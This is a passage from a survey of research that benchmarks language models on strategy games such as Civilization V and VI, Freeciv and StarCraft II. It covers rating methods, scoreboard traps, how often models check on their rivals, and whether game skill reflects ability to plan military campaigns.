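The estimators have **construct validity** if they rely on facts that make strategic sense. In the simplest one, a logistic regression, the strongest signs of trouble were trailing the leader in technologies and social policies, and the strongest good sign was a large share of the total score. But the main network made little use of its information about war, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues give two likely reasons. The score already reflects military success, and a record of a single turn can't show whether a campaign is gaining or losing momentum. This is a significant gap if the ratings are meant to measure how well a model sustains a conflict.

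**Convergent validity** is the degree to which different estimators give similar ratings. The rating lists had an average rank correlation of 0.925, so the results are unlikely to depend on the choice of estimator. The ratings could still be wrong, because all the estimators learned from the same games and mostly from the same facts, and so could share the same errors.

### How the models compared with the built-in strategist

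The benchmark covers seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and five Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5). Across 307 games, each model played in two setups. In one, it received the full game report every turn. In the other, GPT-OSS-120B, a relatively weak model, summarised the details about cities, armies and recent events, and the playing model could specify what the summaries should focus on.

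The built-in AI's strategist has a rating of 1500 by definition. None of the language models reliably exceeded it, but four versions came so close that the differences could be chance. These were Kimi-K2.5 (1503), Qwen-3.5 (1496) and MiniMax-M2.5 (1491) with summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1497) without them. The reported p-values imply 95% margins of roughly 15 points either way for Kimi and 40 for Sonnet, so some models' ratings are less certain than others. The built-in AI is a serious opponent because volunteers have worked on its rules for more than a decade, while the models had only a short prompt.

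All the models beat a "null" agent, which had a rating of 1339. This agent resets its strategic settings to their defaults every turn and picks technologies and policies at random, while the game's AI still moves its units and runs its cities. It is close to the control that the first Vox Deorum experiments lacked. The built-in strategist rated 161 points higher, so by the Elo formula it should finish ahead of the null agent in about 72% of comparisons. If the same strengths applied to winning whole games, a null agent facing seven built-in players would win about 5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an equal player. Strategy therefore matters in this set-up, but a player with almost none should still finish ahead in more than a quarter of comparisons because the game's AI carries out the moves competently.

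Summaries helped some models and hurt others.

| Model | Games | Rating with full reports | Rating with summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 | 76 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 167 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

Sonnet is 61 points ahead of Kimi with full reports but 105 points behind with summaries. A benchmark that used only one of these scaffolds would have shown a clear winner, but the choice of scaffold would have determined which model won. Summaries also cut the cost of Sonnet's part in a game from about $52 to $36, so a user who considered only cost might have chosen the worse version.

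The cause of Sonnet's drop is unclear. Sonnet gave the summariser plenty of instructions, so it wasn't ignoring the tool. It may have lost details that it could use but the other models couldn't. Having each model write its own summaries would show whether the drop comes from summarising itself or from using a weaker model to do it.

### Goals and changes of goal

Turn-by-turn records also show what each model was aiming for. Sonnet focused most consistently on one goal, pursuing a science victory for 65% of the game with full reports and 78% with summaries. In nearly 90% of its games, both versions of Sonnet committed heavily to science, so they competed for the same victory and lowered each other's chances.

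Some models looked much stronger when they pursued one kind of victory. Kimi with summaries, for example, rated 1612 in the games where it mainly pursued conquest. But that rating comes from 17 games, and with seven models, two versions and four kinds of victory, a few high ratings will turn up by luck. There is also a selection effect, because a model that happens to conquer a neighbour early may then commit to conquest, and its early success will be wrongly attributed to the strategy.

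Most models changed their victory goal between two and six times a game, while the built-in strategist did so about 20 times. The models mostly switched when their estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the chance each of eight equal players would have. Chen and colleagues call this pattern reactive and leave open whether it reflects a lack of initiative or healthy persistence. The low chances don't by themselves show that losing prompts a switch. Once one player pulls ahead, most of the others fall below 12.5%, so a model that switched at random moments would usually do so from a losing position too. A better test would compare the turns on which a model switched with those on which the same model kept its goal.

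Each model seems to have its own pattern of switching between goals. The two versions of the same model switched in similar ways (an average correlation of 0.76), while the patterns of different models were barely correlated (0.07).

Newer models are now available. Anthropic alone has released Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 since Sonnet 4.5, as well as several larger models. The results show that language models from late 2025 and early 2026 could match a good rule-based strategist in Civilization V, but not whether those from late 2026 can beat it.

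### How many games are enough?

To see how many games a rating needs to stabilize, Chen and colleagues added each player's games one at a time and recalculated. Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, while others kept moving until 50 or 60. A few strong early games put Qwen-3.5 with full reports near 1550, above the game's built-in AI strategist, but its rating fell to about 1450 by 20 games and ended at 1421. Many experiments in this field stop at 10 or 20 games. If Chen and colleagues had stopped early, they would have reported that Qwen beat the built-in strategist.

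Even so, the method needs far fewer games than counting wins would. Model fees for all 307 games came to $10,497 before discounts, or about $34 per game, and each game ran for around 24 hours.

### Scoreboard traps

The estimator in the Civilization V CivBench learns only from games as people or programs played them, so it has no data on how the same position would have turned out with different random events. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) introduces CivHarness, a tool for Freeciv that produces this kind of data. It saves a game, restores it, and plays it forward several times with different random seeds. Researchers can also give the player different orders from the same saved turn and compare the results.

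They used it to measure how often the score misleads. Let Y(s) be a player's average final score when Freeciv's built-in AI plays position s to the end eight times. Two positions form a "scoreboard trap" if

score(s₁) > score(s₂) but Y(s₁) < Y(s₂).

In a trap, the player who is ahead now will end up behind. Founding cities can create one because it lowers the score at first. Liu and colleagues took pairs of positions from different games, at most ten turns apart, and kept only the pairs whose outcomes clearly differed.

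They then did the same for seven other games, using the number that each game shows its players or a simple count of material.

| Game | What a player can see | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |
| Go (9 by 9) | Lead in area | 39% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Freeciv | Score | 26% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% |
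| Catan | Visible victory points | 14% |
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |

Freeciv's average covers a steep fall in the share of pairs that were traps, from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. In the first tenth, the score was a slightly worse guide than a coin toss. The score is therefore least useful when a player makes the investments that decide the rest of the game. Differences between maps don't fully explain the problem, because even among training games that started from the same save, the player with the higher score finished behind in about a fifth of the clearly decided pairs up to turn 69.

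Liu and colleagues also report that longer games are more misleading, with a trap rate of 30% in 60-turn games and 54% in 80-turn games. That trend may not hold, because it is based on ten games of each length and their 120-turn games had a lower trap rate than either.

All these Freeciv measurements use the final score as the outcome, rather than victory. If Freeciv's score undervalues some routes to victory, as Civilization V's does, so will the measurements. The replays also show only how a position turns out when the built-in AI plays it, and a language model that can't defend a large empire might do better from a smaller one.

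### Training a judge on replays

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can recognize the traps. They gave the models written descriptions of two positions, including every player's score and the player's own gold, technologies, cities and units, and asked which would end better. On trap pairs, six off-the-shelf models chose correctly only 26% to 34% of the time, with GPT-6 Astra doing best. Adding a warning to the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised the five larger models' accuracy to only 32% to 38%.

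The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 10,800 pairs labelled with the real outcomes. This judge, CivTelescope, was right on 77.5% of trap pairs. It also beat Astra on ordinary pairs, 88% to 82%, so it hadn't merely learned to prefer the lower score.

Trap pairs are by definition those where the higher score is the wrong choice, so a model can do badly on them without being worse than chance overall. If 26% of pairs are traps, Astra would be right on about 69% of all pairs and CivTelescope on about 85%. Always choosing the higher score would give the right answer on 74%, slightly better than Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026.

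A judge's accuracy on traps depended heavily on the source of its training labels. Liu and colleagues trained one judge on replay outcomes and another on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions about the same 3,592 pairs. The first was right on 61% of traps and the second on 39%. Saving money on long games by asking a strong model who is winning would have reproduced the scoreboard's errors in Freeciv.

CivTelescope's skill carried over only partly to other rules. Under Freeciv's older "classic" rules, which it hadn't seen in training, it was right on 59% of traps. Astra was right on 49%, and the difference could be due to chance.

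### Using the judge to train a player

A method that recognises good positions can also be used to train a model to reach them. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to play Freeciv against three built-in opponents. They compared rewards based on the final score, changes in the current score, and changes in CivTelescope's estimate.

CivTelescope only compares positions, so the researchers gave each position a numerical value by comparing it with four reference positions whose final scores they knew. If a position would probably beat about half of them, its value is near the middle of their final scores. An order is rewarded when the position's value rises afterwards.

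Training started with the last 20 turns of the game and moved back in phases to full games of 120 turns. The table shows the improvement in final score in each phase, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Current score | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| CivTelescope | 0.6 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
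| Current score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.2 |
| Final score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.2 |

CivTelescope helped most with 80 turns left, where traps are still common. It was a poor guide in the opening, because it could hardly tell one early position from another. For full games, Liu and colleagues therefore combined two rewards and shifted the weight between them. At turn u, CivTelescope's share is

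w(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u − 35)/5)),

which is about 5% at turn 20, half at turn 35 and 95% at turn 50. They call the whole training method CivMarshmallow, after the psychology experiment in which children could have a second marshmallow if they waited.

These hybrid rewards gave the largest gains in the last phase, but their lead over the current score (5.2 points against 4.9) is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The final players were also almost equal in full games, averaging 23.35 points with the better hybrid, 23.29 with the current score, 23.21 with the final score and 22.37 with the other hybrid. The better judge gave a clear advantage in the middle of the game, but there is no good evidence that it produced a better player.

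Training of any kind made far more difference than the choice of reward. The same model averaged 7.4 points before training and 13.2 with a version of SAGA, the scaffold by Jin and colleagues. But 42% of that version's orders were invalid in this interface, so the test may not have been fair. The comparison also omits Freeciv's own AI, so there is no outside standard for judging the 23 points.

CivHarness may be more useful for testing models than for training them. A researcher could restore a game to just before a model declared war, then compare several continuations with the war to several without it. One long game would then yield a measurement for every important decision. If the built-in AI plays the continuations, they need no calls to a language model.

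### Splitting ability into separate scores

Another way to get more out of each game is to measure several abilities separately. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DSGBench*, use six games, including StarCraft II, a Civilization game and Diplomacy, and give each model five scores: strategic planning, real-time decision-making, social reasoning, team collaboration and adaptive learning. Each score combines several measures. For planning in Civilization, these are the growth of the economy, the rate of founding cities, progress in technology, the share of land settled and the growth of the army. The benchmark rescales each measure's average R to a common range,

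(R − minimum)/(maximum − minimum),

and adds the results up with fixed weights.

The six models date from 2023 and 2024 and played ten matches per scenario. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest planning score, 73 out of 100, with GPT-4o next at 55. GPT-4o was best at social reasoning and Llama 3.1 70B at real-time decisions. A developer can learn more from these separate scores than from a single win rate, especially when weak models lose nearly every game.

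But Tang and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and don't test whether the measures predict victory. Measures of economic and army growth are much like the in-game score and can mislead in the same ways. The measures also capture less than their labels suggest. "Adaptive learning" combines the win rate with the share of orders that the game could carry out, so a model could score well without ever changing its plan. The overall ranking is also sensitive to the weights. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6 if all five scores count equally.

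### Short games and many matches

Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing shorter games. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play chess, checkers, poker and seven other games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches between 39 current models, 8,838 of them in chess. The 95% intervals on the overall ratings are about 14 points wide. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played about evenly with the built-in strategist in Civilization V, ranks 35th.

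This precision comes partly from short games and partly from a large budget. Outside poker, a match costs a little over $3, about a tenth as much as a game in the Civilization V CivBench, but the whole project cost $1.44 million, about 137 times as much as that benchmark. Most of these games also lack what makes Civilization worth testing. Chess players, for example, don't build an economy, and a mistake in the opening doesn't take 200 turns to show.

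Game Arena's method of scheduling matches could carry over to long games. Its software repeatedly estimates how certain the order of each pair of models is, and schedules fewer matches for pairs whose order is already clear. This reduced the number of matches by 62% compared with a fixed schedule. Pairs at least 500 points apart in strength played 16% of their maximum number of matches, while those within 40 points played 96%.

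In Civilization V, the four best versions and the built-in strategist are within 12 Elo points of each other, so a scheduler would save little when comparing them. A player with a 12-point lead would be expected to come out ahead in 51.7% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead, researchers would need about 6,500 independent comparisons between the two players.

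## Where do long plans break down?

A rating shows which player is stronger, but not where a losing player's plan went wrong. The Civilization VI CivBench, which Andrews and colleagues published in September 2026, records every request a model makes to the game and every plan it writes down, so researchers can compare what the model knew with what it could have found out, and its actions with its plans. In 23 full games, the models often failed to look up information they needed and often didn't carry out their plans for the next few turns.

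### A game seen through questions

The benchmark gives a model 76 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The model uses 27 of them to look things up and most of the others to give orders, such as moving a unit, choosing what a city produces or proposing a trade. A "narration layer" uses fixed rules to turn the answer to each query into a short text, and the model sees no pictures.

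In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Liam Wilkinson (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, gives an example of what the model sees on turn 150 of a game as Poland. The four-line overview of the whole game includes Poland's score, gold, current research, and totals of three cities and four units, but no locations. The model learns from a separate query about its units that an enemy Man-at-Arms is two tiles from a city.

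Wilkinson uses the term "sensorium effect" to mean that a model misses anything it doesn't request information about. A person playing the same game sees armies move and notifications appear without having to ask for updates.

The model gets some information without asking for it. According to Glama's *civ6-mcp*, a copy of the software's documentation, the report at the end of each turn lists damaged units, finished production and threats near the player's cities. This information is mostly local and immediate. Slow and distant dangers are the easiest to miss, because a rival can be close to a religious or cultural victory without attacking anyone.

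All the models receive the same playbook, a guide of more than 200 lines that the developers refined over ten games. It sets targets, such as four or five cities by turn 100, and recommends checking diplomacy, the spread of religions, and progress towards all six kinds of victory every 20 turns. It also has the model end each turn with a diary entry covering what happened, how it compares with its rivals, any problems with the tools, its plans for the next five to ten turns, and what it expects to happen.

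### Three wins in 23 games

Four models played against the game's built-in AI in April 2026. A game counted only if it used the fixed version of the software and playbook, reached a natural end or the turn limit, and left a complete log. The dataset's Hugging Face page also lists a filter against "save scumming" (reloading an old save to undo a bad result).

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats | Defeats with no check on victory progress in the last 20 turns |
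|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 3 | 20 | 8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 won two games and GPT-5.4 won none, which is poor evidence that Claude is better. If the two models were equally good and won two of their 16 games between them, Claude would get both wins 23% of the time. A test across all four models gives p = 0.53, so Andrews and colleagues call the sample a pilot and don't rank the models.

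Other results were hardly better at telling the models apart. Andrews and colleagues compared 13 measures on the main map, including final gold, science output and number of cities. Eleven of them varied so much between games by the same model that they could not show whether the models differed. The clearest exception was the share of the map explored by turn 100 (p = 0.0065). If the 13 measures were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low by chance about 8% of the time.

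The models mostly expanded as planned early in the game. By turn 100, Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged 4.7 cities and Gemini averaged 4.0, all within the playbook's target, while Kimi had 3 in its only game. The models could follow advice about a visible, immediate task, but they still lost 20 of the 23 games.

### How often the models checked on their rivals

The first of the benchmark's two measures is the Proactive Monitoring Rate:

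monitoring rate = queries about the wider strategic situation / all tool calls, leaving out infrastructure calls.

Strategic queries made up 0.96% to 2.13% of the four models' tool calls. At 1.5%, a game with 5,000 tool calls would include 75 strategic queries.

These percentages are not as bad as they sound, because moving units and running cities takes so many calls that even a careful player would have a low rate. A model that made all three recommended checks every 20 turns would make 45 such queries in 300 turns, only 0.9% of 5,000 calls.

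Under the playbook's schedule, a 300-turn game should include 15 checks on victory progress, but the models averaged between 3.7 and 10 per game, or one every 30 to 75 turns. They didn't check more often as the end approached, when checking mattered most.

Andrews and colleagues describe this as a problem of allocating attention, since each query takes time and adds text to the model's context. But the missing checks would have added only about five to eleven calls to a game with thousands, so time and context are unlikely to be why the model skipped them. It seems more likely that nothing in its immediate situation prompted it to check.

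### Missed warnings

In all 20 defeats, checking victory progress would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the game ended. In eight of them, the model made no such check during the last 20 turns, although the playbook's schedule called for at least one in that period.

The number of misses is about what we would expect given how rarely the models check. A model that checks every 30 turns will miss a given 20-turn period a third of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns will miss it 73% of the time. The models missed the 20-turn period in 40% of defeats, but with only 20 defeats, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

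In the other 12 defeats, the model did check during the last 20 turns. It may have found out too late, responded badly, or been too weak to do anything. To prevent a science victory, for example, a player may need an army near the rival's launch site, and building one and moving it there can take more than 20 turns. The results therefore don't show that the model would have won any of these games by checking more often.

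### The game that France won

Wilkinson's account opens with a game in which the warning came much too late. Judging by the file name of the accompanying video, the player was a Claude model. By mid-game, it had the dominant trade network and alliances on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory.

French culture, however, had been spreading into every city on the map for about a hundred turns. To win by culture in Civilization VI, a player has to attract enough tourists from the other civilizations. By the time the model recognised the threat, France's tourism was too well established to stop peacefully. After several countermeasures failed, the model built two nuclear devices and levelled the French city of Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, but by a different type of victory from the cultural one the model was trying to block.

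Under the playbook's schedule, the model would have made about five checks in those hundred turns. An early check would have left it time for milder responses, such as investing in its own culture. The nuclear attack also targeted only one of the ways France could win. The model may have overlooked the other route as well, or noticed it but been unable to block it.

Wilkinson writes that the tools the model built to respond didn't work, so the loss was partly a software problem. With working tools, the model might have contained France without nuclear weapons, even after noticing so late. It played well for 200 turns and still lost to something it didn't look for, but one game isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

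Wilkinson describes a similar failure in a game where the model played India, whose leader, Gandhi, favours religion. For 76 turns, France was converting the map to Catholicism while the model built up a strong lead in science. The model had instructions to monitor religion and a tool for doing so. Chen and colleagues found that models in Civilization V mostly changed their victory goal when they were already behind, which late discovery could also help explain.

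### Plans that stayed in the diary

The second measure concerns the models' own plans. Andrews and colleagues call the problem the "reflection-action gap" and measure it with a score called RAG@10, the share of commitments in the diary that the model carries out within ten turns. Partly executed commitments get half credit:

RAG@10 = (executed + ½ × partly executed) / all commitments.

Despite the name, a higher score means a smaller gap. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the commitments from the diaries and judged whether the player had carried them out. One of the researchers independently labelled 50 of the commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92%.

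The sample contains 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 games. The researchers also measured the score after five and 20 turns. After 20 turns, the models had carried out 77 commitments fully and 26 partly, and had not carried out the other 39. Counting each partly completed commitment as half gives a score of (77 + 13)/142, or 63.4%. The table's counts for each model are the ones that fit its percentages.

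| Model | Commitments | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| All three | 142 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

When the models carried something out, they usually did so within ten turns. Allowing 20 turns added less than six points overall, so delay explains only a small part of the gap.

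The differences between models are uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap and Gemini's score is based on 19 commitments. The sample also wasn't random and covers only about two turns per game. Claude had the lowest score but two of the three wins, which is weak evidence, given so few games, against treating the score as a measure of playing strength.

Abandoning a plan can be the right choice. If a model writes that it will found a city by a river in five turns and a rival settles there first, the model should drop the plan, but doing so lowers its score, which is the share of plans it carries out. A player who ignored all new information and carried out every plan would score 100%.

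Some unexecuted commitments are hard to excuse in this way, including "Found second city", "Build campuses in new cities" (campuses are science districts) and "Check victory progress". Checking victory progress takes a single query, which the model can make at any time, and no event in the game makes it a bad idea. When a model writes it down and doesn't do it for ten turns, forgetting is the most likely explanation.

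The diary may not prevent this, because once an entry has dropped out of the model's context, the model can use the plan in it only by requesting the entry with another tool. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* uses the term "strategic drift" for a similar loss of coherence over time, and EpicStar's records of past games are meant to reduce it.

The logs are public, so someone could use them to check how much of the gap comes from forgetting. For each commitment the model didn't carry out, they could look for a later diary entry that gives a reason for dropping it. If no later entry mentions the plan, the model probably forgot it.

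### What the benchmark leaves open

Both measures depend on the playbook, which tells models to write down concrete actions. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore shows how well models carry out plans they were asked to make. A model might follow through better on plans it made for its own reasons. The researchers couldn't simply leave the playbook out, because only 21% of earlier runs with more basic software reached a natural end.

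The wording of the playbook may also matter. Earlier versions had strict rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn, but the developers softened them into advice to let the models behave more naturally. A model that checks every 40 turns instead of the recommended 20 is therefore not breaking a rule.

The study also has no scripted player for comparison. A simple script that checked victory progress every 20 turns and carried out everything on its list would do very well on both measures but might still lose every game. A person playing through the same 76 tools would be another useful control, because people might also overlook French culture if they had to request information about it in writing. Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Beyond All Reason, where people used the same interface as the models and did far better.

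Similar failures also occur outside games, so they are less likely to be specific to Civilization VI or this playbook. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs. It found that they usually had the basic skills but overlooked information that came up during the task, forgot what they had learned early on, and failed to correct errors they had already noticed. The agents included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than the models in the Civilization VI games.

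Longer plans also seem to break down more often. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three open models wrote plans and then acted one step at a time with the plan available to them. On a set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out all the steps in order for 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten, and 6% with more than ten. This is roughly the pattern that would result if the model had an 80% chance of keeping to each step, so a model can be fairly reliable at each step and still rarely complete a long plan as written.

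### Possible remedies

Andrews and colleagues propose two kinds of remedy but have not tested either in Civilization VI. One is for the software to make the checks instead of relying on the model to remember them. It could run the victory report every 20 turns and show it to the model, or raise an alarm when a rival gets close to winning.

*From Evidence to Action (2026)* gives some reason to expect this to help. It tested ten combinations of model and scaffold on simulated office-style tasks with serious consequences. Agents often acted before they had investigated enough, and some went ahead even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. They reacted more strongly to claims that conflicted with the evidence than to missing evidence. If models respond more to information in front of them than to missing information, an alarm should work better than advice to investigate.

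The closest tests in games had mixed results. SAGA did much better in Freeciv with its regular reviews than without them, but the triggers for critical events in Beyond All Reason made no clear difference. Neither system checked for a slow cultural victory.

A separate agent could also keep watch, but the player would have to act on its reports. The helper agents in Swerdlow's Brood War matches rarely communicated, so adding another may not be enough.

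The second remedy is to keep reminding the model of its commitments, for example with a list of tasks that stays in the prompt until the model completes them. Oota and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which software controlled the order of the steps. It raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The gain on household tasks may not carry over to strategy games, because the best method there was to try several plans and keep the one that worked best, which a player can't do mid-game.

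Strict enforcement would also make a player keep to a plan that no longer made sense. It might be better to require the model to mark each overdue item on the list as done, postponed or dropped, and to give a reason. The model could then still change its plan, and researchers could tell whether it had changed the plan or forgotten it.

Both remedies would move some of the work from the model to the scaffold. That is fine for someone who only wants a stronger player, but a fixed list of alarms covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The list is easy to write for Civilization VI because the game's six kinds of victory are known in advance.

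Testing the remedies by counting wins would be expensive. If scheduled checks doubled the win rate from 13% to 26%, researchers would need about 145 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the benchmark's prices, those games would cost between $9,000 and $66,000. Replaying saved games, as CivHarness does for Freeciv, would be cheaper. After a defeat, researchers could restart the game several times from the turn when the rival's threat first became detectable, and warn the model about the threat in only some of the runs. If the model lost just as often with the warning, then either it responded badly or its position was already lost.

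## What do these games show about planning a sustained conflict?

Someone planning a war that lasts for months must do at least eight things: stick to an aim, divide production between economic growth and military force, infer what a hidden opponent intends, notice unexpected threats, recover from losses, coordinate subordinates, bargain and deceive, and act where the rules are unknown. The games that researchers have connected to language models test six of these, at least in part.

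| Demand | Closest tests so far | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an aim for months | Civilization VI (Andrews and colleagues), by comparing written plans with later actions | Real duration, since a game takes hours |
| Dividing production between growth and force | Freeciv (Jin and colleagues) and StarCraft II (Ma and colleagues) | Supply lines |
| Inferring a hidden opponent's intentions | The fortified base in Beyond All Reason (Kim and colleagues) | Opponents who change their minds or set traps |
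| Noticing unexpected threats | Rivals' progress towards victory in Civilization VI | Threats that the playbook doesn't list |
| Recovering from losses | None that measures it separately | – |
| Coordinating subordinates | Helper agents in StarCraft II (Li and colleagues) and Brood War | Subordinates with aims of their own |
| Bargaining and deceiving | Diplomacy and *Age of LLM* | Governments and publics that have to accept the deal |
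| Acting where the rules are unknown | None. The Red Alert benchmark in *From Winning to Understanding* varies rule styles, and *Age of LLM* explains its new rules | Working out the rules from play |

Full games contain many losses, but no study here has measured how well a model recovers from one. Researchers could do this with CivHarness, the tool that saves and replays Freeciv games, by restarting many games just after the fall of a city and comparing the model's results with those of the built-in AI from the same positions.

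A bigger difference from real war is that, in most of these games, the model is either told the rules or has probably read about the game. Real commanders may not know how well a new weapon works or whether an ally will join in.

The tests also overlap in what they measure. Kim and colleagues had people rate how strongly each of their mini-games called on different strategic demands. Every mini-game scored highest on the demand it was designed to test but also drew on others, so a model that loses to an announced attack may have misjudged the enemy, run its economy badly or put its units in the wrong place.

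### Do the results understate the ability?

A model that loses with one scaffold may still be a good planner. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash with four scaffolds, playing 30 duels with each at the easiest of their three levels. The model won 17% of its games with the Chain of Summarization, 43% with a scaffold adapted from LLM-PySC2, 80% with one adapted from SwarmBrain, an earlier StarCraft II system, and 100% with Kim and colleagues' own scaffold.

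At the two harder levels, however, Gemini did far worse than people using the same interface, even with the best of these scaffolds. The interface therefore gives a player enough information and control to win, so the weakness lies in the model or the rest of the scaffold. A better scaffold alone might close the gap.

A time limit can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the STAR war game by Li and colleagues, Kimi K2 Thinking was unbeaten with unlimited time but lost most of its timed matches. The untimed result is more relevant to staff officers planning next month's campaign, because they have hours to think. But time pressure can't explain the losses in Civilization VI or Beyond All Reason, because neither game advanced until the model responded.

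The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The players in both Civilization benchmarks date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since. The evidence on newer ones is mixed. GPT-6 Astra won every match in Brood War Bench, but its judgments of Freeciv positions were slightly worse than relying on the score alone. Judging positions is different from playing, so only new games would show how much the latest models have improved.

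### Do they overstate it?

Wins, on the other hand, can overstate how well a model plans. The rules of these games are public, and players have spent years working out and writing down good strategies. Memorised moves are useless because every game presents a new situation, but a memorised plan can still work. For example, founding several cities early is good advice on most maps.

The three wins that Andrews and colleagues recorded in Civilization VI are also weak evidence about war. All three were science victories on the same map, and no model in the benchmark has yet won by force. The models lost all four games in a scenario that allows only a military victory. They may be no worse at conquest than at science victories, because even if they won as often in this scenario as on the other map (3 games in 19), they would lose four in a row about half the time.

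A StarCraft guide describes plans that people have tried thousands of times under nearly the same rules that the model will face. Models have probably read military history as well as game guides, and human officers also study strategy before they go to war, but nobody can write a guide to the next war from that kind of repeated testing.

The software that carries out a model's orders can also inflate its results. In Civilization V, the game's AI moves the units competently whatever strategy the model chooses. Human commanders rely on subordinates too, but people get tired, misunderstand orders and sometimes refuse them. In StarCraft II, the model did much worse when Li and colleagues replaced the scripts that carried out its orders with helper agents that made mistakes.

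Most of these games also leave out logistics and politics. In StarCraft II, a player can use minerals mined at one base to train soldiers at another on the far side of the map, and the soldiers need no food or fuel. Players don't have to persuade a parliament to fund the war or the public to accept casualties.

A defender of the games could reply that every test simplifies, but this defence is stronger when a model loses than when it wins. A model that can't keep to a plan without these complications is unlikely to manage with them, whereas a model that wins could still fail once they are added.

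### Is skill at a game sufficient, or even necessary?

Skill at a war game isn't sufficient for wider planning. AlphaStar succeeded at StarCraft II, but it couldn't have played Civilization or drafted a peace offer.

A language model's win may be stronger evidence of wider ability than AlphaStar's if the model had no practice at the game, since it must then be applying something it learned elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for systems such as HIMA, whose specialists trained on professional StarCraft II matches. Researchers could test for wider ability directly by training a model on Civilization and checking whether it gets better at an unrelated planning task, such as running a relief operation.

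Planning a war doesn't require knowledge of any particular game, since generals planned wars long before there were computers. But playing these games also draws on general abilities, such as keeping to a plan through hundreds of decisions, and a model without those abilities might be unable to plan a conflict well.

Researchers could test whether a model can plan a conflict well without playing these games well. They could take models that lose at Civilization VI and have them plan a campaign in a refereed exercise against human staff officers. Experts would judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. One clearly good plan from these models would show that skill at the games is not necessary for planning well. If all the models planned badly, that would fit the view that it is necessary, but both failures might have another cause, such as poor memory. Giving the same models better memory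 and repeating both tests would help to separate the explanations.

### What have military researchers tried?

A US Army experiment is a partial version of such a test. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to draft courses of action, the military term for proposed plans. GPT-4 Turbo played far below expert level in TextStarCraft II.

Their scenario, Operation TigerClaw, runs on a modified StarCraft II map. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, have to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The system works as follows:

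1. The model receives the mission, the terrain, excerpts from military doctrine, and the type and position of every unit on both sides.
2. It gives each friendly unit one order, either to advance to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy.
3. A person reviews the plan and can ask for changes in plain English.
4. The battle starts, and the units follow their orders to the end without further help from the model.

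Each version of COA-GPT generated five plans, and each plan was simulated ten times. A plan earned 10 points for every unit that advanced across a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for every friendly unit destroyed and every retreat across a bridge. Even without human feedback, the text-only version outscored the earlier reinforcement-learning agents on average, the best of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert who controlled the units throughout, and COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units.

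This is a good result for a model released in 2023, but it tests only a small part of planning. The model knew where every enemy was, and the enemy either held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. The human feedback also contained tactical advice, such as sending both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The model did not have to manage production or save forces for a later battle. Goecks and Waytowich plan to add an enemy with its own intentions and strategies.

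Chinese military researchers have also worked with StarCraft II. Members of the Laboratory for Big Data and Decision at the National University of Defense Technology developed LLM-PySC2 with researchers at Nankai University. Li and colleagues say they wanted to give language models a more realistic and less restricted test of decision-making.

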